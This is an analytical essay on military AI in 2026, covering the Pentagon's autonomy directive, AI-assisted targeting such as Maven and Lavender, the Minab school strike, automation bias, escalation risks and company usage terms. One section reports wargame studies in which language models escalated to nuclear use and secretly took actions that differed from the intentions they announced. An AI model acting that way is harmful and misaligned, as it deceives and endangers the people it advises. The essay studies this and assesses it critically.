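The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The new version must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI but also for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable systems.

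The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This mostly describes supervision during an attack and correction afterwards. A drone could meet the definition if its users watched it hit the wrong lorry and then fixed the software. The memorandum doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force, though it doesn't require the Pentagon to remove that standard.

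Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon to warn against a revision that shortened testing, reduced safeguards or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. His office said he was concerned about American and allied troops and about civilians in countries that host them.

A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write the requirement for human judgement and the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene or stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses.

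The draft looks stricter than the current directive, which permits autonomous weapons without live supervision. If lawmakers require a working way to intervene throughout the flight, a munition whose link is jammed might no longer qualify. If an option to stop it before launch or a self-destruct timer is enough, the bill would change much less. The committee's text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee isn't hostile to these weapons.

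The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive since then, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. A newer one could exist without the public knowing, as the revised targeting doctrine did for some weeks before Bloomberg reported on it.

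## Does a person who approves each strike control it?

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon don't cover decision-support systems, because a person formally selects the target. But the software can determine most of what that person sees. An officer who approves a strike on a building may know little about it except that it appeared near the top of a list.

### How software proposes a target

The software first has to combine information from many places. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. They can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents, often in formats that don't match. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting such data and 3% analysing it.

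The software then looks for candidate targets. It can flag objects in video, or compare people's records, such as phone contacts and movements, with those of known fighters and score the resemblance. As with a drone's detector, a lower threshold produces more candidates and more mistakes. Even a high score doesn't prove that someone is a fighter, since a fighter's landlord or cousin may call many of the same numbers.

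Finally, the software ranks the candidates and a person accepts or rejects each one. To reject a candidate, the reviewer needs some reason to doubt it. The reviewer may find one if they can see the original images and their dates, but a label and a score alone provide very little basis for doubt.

These systems save a lot of labour. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people in a US Army corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. But a smaller team also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

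### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claims about careless approval concern Lavender, a program that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a report for the Israeli magazine +972, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting in the war. They said that the army depended almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and that the program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Fortune (2024), which could not independently verify the sources' claims, wrote that the program reportedly scored people from 1 to 100.

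One officer told Abraham that he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The officers said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, a figure that +972 reported came from a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Checking that a target was male would not reveal that Lavender had wrongly marked a man as a militant.

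The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account. In *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), published by The Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. In a more detailed explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It says a second tool, Habsora, suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to research. The IDF says neither tool's output can be the sole basis for a target.

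Both sides agree that people approved the strikes, so they disagree mainly about what those people had to check first. The IDF mostly describes its rules, while Abraham's sources describe what happened in the early weeks. Both accounts could be true if officers under pressure skipped an independent examination that the rules required. But the sources also say the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists, which would contradict the rules as the IDF states them. A program that scores people by how likely they are to be militants is also hard to describe as just a database.

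The sources are anonymous, but accounts from six people with first-hand experience are fairly strong evidence that some officers worked this way, though they can't show how common it was. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The military could answer much of this criticism by publishing how often its analysts rejected Lavender's suggestions.

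### A thousand targets in a day

More of the evidence about the 2026 war with Iran comes from officials. Pentagon officials gave the count of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (The Washington Times, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using advanced AI tools and said these could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

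The AI's contribution to the target list is less certain. The main account comes from *The Washington Post*, which cited three people familiar with Maven, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Two sources told the *Post* that as planners prepared for a possible attack, Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) repeats this account and adds that Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

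The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* goes further and credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. This probably confuses the number of targets American forces struck with the number the software proposed. Claude may not have been the only chatbot involved. A senior Pentagon official has claimed that the military used xAI's Grok in the strikes, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

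A day has 86,400 seconds, so one reviewer working through all of that first day without sleep would have had about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. In general, *n* reviewers who share *N* targets over a time *T* have an average of *nT*/*N* for each.

| Reviewers working at any one time | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 1,000 targets in 48 hours |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 2 min 53 s |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes |
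| 100 | 2 h 24 min | 4 h 48 min |

An army needs 300 people to keep 100 reviewers on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts. If two people must review each target, each has half as long to spend on it.

The figure of 86 seconds per target leaves out any work that people did before the first day, so it doesn't measure how long anyone actually spent on a target. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the operation followed months of preparation. Officers and military lawyers can study a fixed target, such as a naval base, long before a war, and may check it again just before the strike. The figure is more useful for targets that appear during the fighting, because nobody can review those in advance, but the Pentagon hasn't published how many of the 1,000 were like this.

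### The school in Minab

On that first day, an American Tomahawk missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International study of satellite images, which found that the school had been inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

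Many people blamed AI at first. Albergotti (2026) reported a different explanation in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign thought the base had probably been on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinised. Reviewers would also have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. According to this account, people missed the new walls, a separate entrance and information that an internet search could have found.

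Investigators later traced the mistake to an old database. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to *Los Angeles Times* findings reported by The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it here.

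The Pentagon's internal review also found too much reliance on AI, according to officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays their account. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven also helped them do in minutes much of the preparation that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

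These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People made the original mistake, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting shows an AI system independently deciding to attack the school. But if the officials are right, staff also relied on the software for a check that its maker says was not part of its function. Staff could assume that the software had verified the record, and the maker could assume that staff had, but neither the software nor the staff had done so.

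Defense One argues that the strike shows Maven moving targets along faster than people can validate them. That may be part of the explanation, but more time alone might not have saved the school. A reviewer with four hours and only the outdated entry would probably have approved the target too. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for newer images or search the internet.

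A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its own review by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), so much of what the public knows about the role of AI comes from anonymous officials.

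### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes cases where people follow the system's suggestion even though other information contradicts it. People can also miss a problem because the system didn't warn them about it, which is close to what the officials describe at Minab.

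Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in a 1999 experiment with students on a simple flight simulator. Everyone had reliable gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid gave no alert for an event, its users noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

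Language models can have a similar effect. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six medical cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

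Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice that supposedly came from a person or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

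People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. People's trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and the adviser's apparent competence also mattered. These results suggest that a short course on AI could make officers more trusting without making them much better at spotting its mistakes. But the study can't establish that, because it compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and didn't train anyone.

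None of these participants approved real strikes. Trained officers may be more careful because somebody could die, or less careful because they are tired and have hundreds of targets to review. An experiment could test this with officers and realistic targeting software, and armies may well have run such experiments in secret.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some of the best wartime evidence concerns the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crew can set it to fire only with their approval or to fire automatically while they supervise. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people on board.

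The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radar missile, and the battery received no signal identifying it as friendly. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was coming at them and fired. The British inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

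Ten days later, another Patriot unit tracked a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, but they were in automatic mode, so they fired. They hit a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights, while the Patriots had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Almost everything the radars detected was therefore friendly, so even rare errors were dangerous, as they are for a drone searching an inhabited area. The task force found that operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, and it recommended giving them more involvement and control.

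A person approved the attack in the first shootdown, and people were supposed to supervise the system in the second. Neither arrangement prevented the error, because the crews had little to judge by except the display, which was wrong. They had a better excuse than someone approving a strike on a fixed building, because a crew that waits too long to fire at a real missile may die, while a school posed no such danger to anyone at Central Command.

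### People make mistakes without software too

Defenders of these systems can cite Minab as evidence for them. Analysts overlooked the school for years, and software that compared old and new satellite images might have caught the change. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps. After the strike, Palantir added functions that look for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. That is promising, though nobody has published how many of the anomalies were real or how many problems the functions missed.

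CSIS also thinks that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. By Cukor's figures, collecting used to take 97% of an analyst's time. If software does the collecting, the analyst could spend the hours saved on examining each target more closely.

But commanders can also use those hours to attack more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, says that armies currently use these systems mainly to produce as many potential high-value targets as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff without the software approve 100 strikes and 2% hit the wrong place, while staff with the software approve 1,000 strikes and 1% hit the wrong place. The error rate halves, but the number of mistakes rises from two to ten. Some of the extra strikes may also save lives, for example by destroying missiles before anyone fires them, so the number of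 mistakes alone doesn't settle the argument.

Early use of Maven offers little evidence that it makes strikes safer. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which describes the strike, also finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm after it was introduced in Somalia. The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can't separate the software's effect from other changes in the war.

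Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice could speed up such errors. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

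### What armies would have to measure

Both Cooper and the IDF say that people make the final decision. Researchers would need to know how often people reject the software's proposed targets before they could judge how much this protects anyone. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewers reject 20. Even if all 20 rejections were correct, the reviewers would still have approved 80 wrong targets.

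A low rejection rate could mean that the software is very good or that nobody is really checking. An army could tell the difference by planting proposals it knows are wrong, with safeguards to ensure that nobody acts on them. Airports do something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. If reviewers caught 95% of the planted errors, their approval would mean much more than if they caught 30%.

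The time spent on each decision would help to explain the results, especially alongside a record of whether the reviewer opened the original images or searched for newer ones. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a tank in an empty field if several analysts have already examined it, but working out from a man's phone records whether he is a militant takes longer.

Researchers would also have to compare errors with and without the software. The fairest way would be to split officers into two groups at random, give only one group the software, ask both to judge the same past targets, and compare their answers with what investigators later learned. Results from actual strikes are harder to interpret because armies may use the software for more difficult targets. Researchers would still need to include the number of strikes as well as the share that went wrong. Investigators would have to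 visit the sites or speak to witnesses where possible, since reviewing the same video may repeat the first mistake.

Neither the United States nor Israel appears to have published rejection rates or decision times for its targeting software, though these should be fairly easy to record on a platform like Maven.

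## Would autonomous weapons make war more likely, and what would giving them up cost?

Armies want autonomous weapons because radio links fail, people react slowly and soldiers are hard to replace. The main strategic objections would hold even if the weapons hit only lawful targets, because they concern how often wars start, how far wars spread and who gets the weapons.

### The military case

The best numbers on jamming come from Ukraine, where terminal guidance raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to estimates that CSIS collected. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who put the rate for manually flown drones higher, at 30–50%. Even from that baseline, terminal guidance roughly halves the number of drones needed per hit. It also makes some long-range strikes possible. In Reuters' *Ukrainian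 Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex says his unit could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 km away without it.

But a pilot still picks the target in these strikes, so a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not remove this benefit, unless it also covered drones whose software is capable of searching for targets. That capability becomes valuable when jamming covers the whole area and no pilot can see a target to mark. Nobody has published hit rates for drones that search for targets in these conditions.

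Communication is normally poor under water, and the Atlantic Council notes that this prevents navies from quickly giving underwater drones new tasks. A war over Taiwan could make the problem severe in the air too. According to the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would give him a month. If a pilot had to approve every target, China could defeat much of that plan by cutting the radio links.

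Defence against missiles is probably the strongest reason to let a machine fire by itself. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 15 km away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in 50 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in about 17. A crew might have time to approve one shot, but not twenty shots at twenty missiles. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, gives the similar example of systems on armoured vehicles that intercept anti-tank rockets automatically. Without these defences more people would die, for little benefit, and the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people wouldn't require giving them up.

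Autonomy could also let one operator manage many drones, though for now this is mostly a prospect. Suppose a flight lasts 20 minutes and the pilot needs two minutes to find and mark a target. If software does the rest of the flying, one pilot can handle ten drones that arrive one after another. If all ten arrive together to overwhelm a defence, either more pilots have to help or software has to select the targets.

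Ukraine is outnumbered and badly wants to keep its soldiers out of combat. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, its forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. CSIS reports that people operated the robots remotely. An army can therefore protect many of its soldiers without letting machines choose targets, as long as its radio links work. Giving up weapons that search for targets would weaken an army most under heavy jamming or mass attack, and this disadvantage will probably grow as jammers improve.

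### Would leaders go to war more easily?

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that autonomous weapons would make war more likely. A government that starts a war loses support at home when its soldiers die, and sending machines instead avoids much of that loss. A strong state could attack a weak one with less opposition from its own public. Two strong states might risk more small clashes, any of which could escalate. More capable autonomous weapons make this problem worse because they can replace more soldiers. The weaker side, with few enemy soldiers to fight, may turn to terrorism or assassination.

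The proposed remedy is to require a significant human presence on the battlefield alongside the machines. That would preserve some of the political risk for leaders who go to war, but only by keeping soldiers in danger, which would be hard to explain to their families.

Research on remotely piloted drones supports part of the argument. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) cites studies in which American presidents, officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. But he argues that drones can also keep a crisis from growing, because a government that loses one has less reason to retaliate.

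He tested this on 28 people with military experience, randomly divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams lost an unarmed drone, and none of them proposed military strikes. The other three lost a crewed plane and its four crew members, and all three proposed strikes. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams proposing strikes were the three that lost crewed planes.

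Seven games is a very small sample, but a survey experiment with military officers supported the result, and some real cases fit it. Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone to Turkey in October 2015, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

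Lin-Greenberg's drones had remote pilots, so his games don't show how a government would react if a machine itself chose to attack. The games also had no opposing team. In a real crisis, an opponent who expected little retaliation might shoot down more drones, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring a stronger response.

The number of wars depends on how many crises begin and what share of them become wars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals have 10 armed crises in a decade and 20% become wars, for a total of two. If uncrewed weapons triple the number of crises but reduce the share that become wars to 5%, the average falls to 1.5 wars, but if the share falls only to 10%, the average rises to three. Nobody knows the real figures, so the claim that these weapons make war more likely is plausible but unproven.

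### Could machines escalate a conflict by reacting to each other?

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9% below its opening level, with much of the drop coming within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Trading programs sped up the fall by reacting to each other's sales. People who worry about "flash wars", a term used in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, think autonomous weapons could set each other off in a similar way.

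In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues give the example of an AI weapon patrolling a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side's weapons also return fire automatically, soldiers on both sides could die before either government knows what happened. The American think tank CNAS (2021) says that people who have handed combat to machines may also find it harder to end a war.

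The comparison with the stock market is imperfect. Prices began to recover in 2010 after an automatic five-second pause in one futures market, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Nobody can pause two armies like that or reverse deaths. But drones take minutes to arrive and eventually run out, whereas a program can repeat a share order thousands of times a second, so the comparison fits cyber defences and missile defences much better than a few slow loitering munitions.

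The best-known test of such escalation is a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It imagined a future conflict between China and the United States with its allies, in which both sides had many autonomous systems. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the main steps were these:

1. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side couldn't see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
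2. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
3. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
4. They sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
5. China fired missiles at their fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In this sequence, though, misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was low-risk, but its opponents responded by killing a submarine crew. Lin-Greenberg's one-sided games couldn't test this danger. The puzzling blockade also came from software that planned military operations, not from a weapon that fired too soon.

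RAND thinks escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. This idea is useful, but it comes from one game with one group of players. In randomised crisis games that CSIS ran in 2023, the level of a rival's AI had no observable effect on experienced players' strategy.

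Governments could reduce some of the risk with clearer rules for encounters between uncrewed vehicles. Existing rules at sea require vessels to keep a lookout at all times, which a vessel without a crew can't literally do. Breaking Defense reports that Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, ran a wargame to explore how to fill such gaps.

### Models that advise on war

Experiments with chatbots are weak evidence about autonomous weapons, although people often cite them in the same argument. A chatbot that advises a general can recommend an invasion but can't fire anything. A loitering munition can't give that kind of advice, but it can start a firefight.

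The early results were discouraging. Stanford HAI, a university institute, describes a simulation in which five language models made decisions for countries in conflict. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. The worst was the only one not trained with human feedback. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China.

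Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, each model predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and the opponent couldn't tell it was accidental.

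The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. They sometimes reduced the violence but never chose to give in or withdraw. Deadlines changed the results a lot. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, because it became much more willing to escalate.

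Other experiments have produced calmer behaviour. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. At first the players avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations.

The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers, and it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

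The number of decisions may explain part of the difference from Payne's results. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, while Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 32 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.981³², or about 46%. Real decisions in a crisis aren't independent, and the two studies used different models and scenarios. But a small chance of a disastrous choice matters much more if an adviser has to choose repeatedly.

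Consistency is another problem. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the answers reordered, and the model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An official who asked for advice once could easily mistake a chance answer for a considered judgement. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

None of this shows that a chatbot would start a nuclear war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks (2026) objects that games between models reveal little about nuclear conflicts that people control. That is fair, but a model could still influence such a conflict by choosing which options a leader sees. Researchers would learn more by giving some officials advice from these models in a realistic exercise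 and comparing their decisions with those of officials who received none.

### Why rivals may build weapons that neither wants

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other state arms itself too. The table uses invented values for the choices of two states, A and B. A's value is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
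|---|---:|---:|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A deploys** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does best if both hold back. But A fears being the only state without the weapons. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from deploying. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than one half. Two states that prefer mutual restraint can therefore end up with the weapons because neither trusts the other enough.

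If being the only side with the weapons is worth 4 instead of 2, deploying is better whatever the other side does. Detection can change this. Suppose A has promised to hold back but deploys in secret, and B has a chance *d* of discovering this in time to deploy too. A can then expect *d* × 1 + (1 − *d*) × 4, or 4 − 3*d*. If B is holding back, cheating is worse for A than holding back too once *d* is more than one third. Detection also reassures B, because B is less likely to be left without the weapons when A has them.

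If the first side to deploy could win before the other caught up, detecting the deployment would help much less. Drones that need only a software update to start searching for targets are a particular worry, because there may be little to see beforehand. But a rival with similar drones could also update them quickly, which would make deploying first less valuable.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that governments may overestimate AI weapons because they fear investing too little, and may even look for conflicts in which to test them. A government that wrongly believes it would gain 4 by deploying alone will act the same way as one that really would.

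Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge objections to arms control. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit, and some scholars think arms control can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. They also discuss more modest confidence-building measures, such as telling rivals more about military AI research, and suggest that each state might benefit from insisting that its *adversaries* keep people in control of their weapons. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer warning of five American missiles was false, which was good for the United States as well as the Soviet Union.

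The table leaves out a lot, including third countries and wars that have already begun. Ukraine, for example, can't expect Russia to hold back in return for its own restraint. A narrower agreement might be easier to reach than a complete ban, because a state that kept terminal guidance and missile defences would lose less if its rival cheated.

### Would the weapons spread?

Small autonomous drones need mostly civilian parts, unlike nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large factories. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of the V-BAT, a swarming drone made by the American company Shield AI. Its AI needs a processor capable of 100 trillion operations per second. The American export limit they cite was 4,800 trillion, 48 times as much. Restrictions on the most advanced chips may slow the training of large AI models, but they don't cover chips like this one. Developers can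 also adapt free software from civilian robotics.

Good military training data is harder to get. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore think protecting this data and the finished models would be more practical than restricting AI research. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their drones' software because an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks.

Human rights groups fear that terrorists and repressive governments will get autonomous weapons as they become cheaper, WGCU reports. A swarm could in theory kill everyone carrying a poster. But terrorists can already attack a crowd with a remotely piloted drone, since usually nobody is jamming it. Autonomy would help them more if they wanted to launch many drones with few people or attack a defended target. With autonomous weapons, a repressive government would need fewer soldiers who were willing to fire on protesters.

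Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider the worldwide spread of autonomous weapons inevitable. Some spread surely is, but a treaty could still make factory-built weapons harder to buy, and a tested weapon is much more useful than a drone modified at home. A treaty would do little about states that refused to join. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that North Korea, which had voted against a UN resolution calling for negotiations on rules, boasted in November 2026 of an AI-enabled torpedo system.

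### What could happen to civilian AI research?

If armies come to depend on AI, governments may start treating AI research as a military secret. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warned in 2024 that this could lead to censorship of publications, travel restrictions and pressure on universities to build weapons. They pointed to American visa bans on some Chinese researchers and to the blacklisting of several Chinese universities over AI weapons work. Their historical example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who led the development of China's rockets after the United States expelled him early in the Cold War.

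They think such restrictions would seriously damage research without stopping the weapons, because the knowledge needed to build them has already spread worldwide. They would rather regulate weapons and military data, and have universities state publicly how much military work they accept. The restrictions they describe are real, but autonomous weapons are only one possible cause. Governments also worry about economic competition and cyberattacks, and the American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 concerned the models' cyber capabilities.

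Their 2025 paper proposes stricter oversight of systems that need modern AI to work, with the risks that brings, and in which the AI contributes to decisions about using force. This would cover some software that only advises commanders, but not ordinary research.

In 2026, Fujimoto and Benz argued that AI researchers should help lead work on arms control. One of their ideas is to monitor and limit the computing power that countries use for military AI, without imposing the same limits on civilian AI. They say researchers still need to test whether more computing power makes military systems more dangerous. Such limits might work for large models that help plan a war, but they look much less promising for small drones, since the V-BAT's processor falls far below the export limit.

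## Can an AI company forbid military uses of its models?

An AI company can normally refuse to sell to an army, or sell with conditions. How well the conditions hold depends on how badly the army wants the product without them and whether the company can tell if the army breaks them.

### Google's staff against Project Maven

When Project Maven started in 2017, Google supplied some of its image recognition. In April 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse in 2019 and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

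The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon still got the work done because other contractors took it over. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, and by December its Gemini chatbot was on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil website. OpenAI had made a similar change in January 2024, when it deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons. Both companies could make these changes alone because they had made the promises only to themselves and the public. Changing a contract requires the customer's agreement, which is why Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon ended up in court.

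### "Any lawful use"

Anthropic was an early and willing military supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

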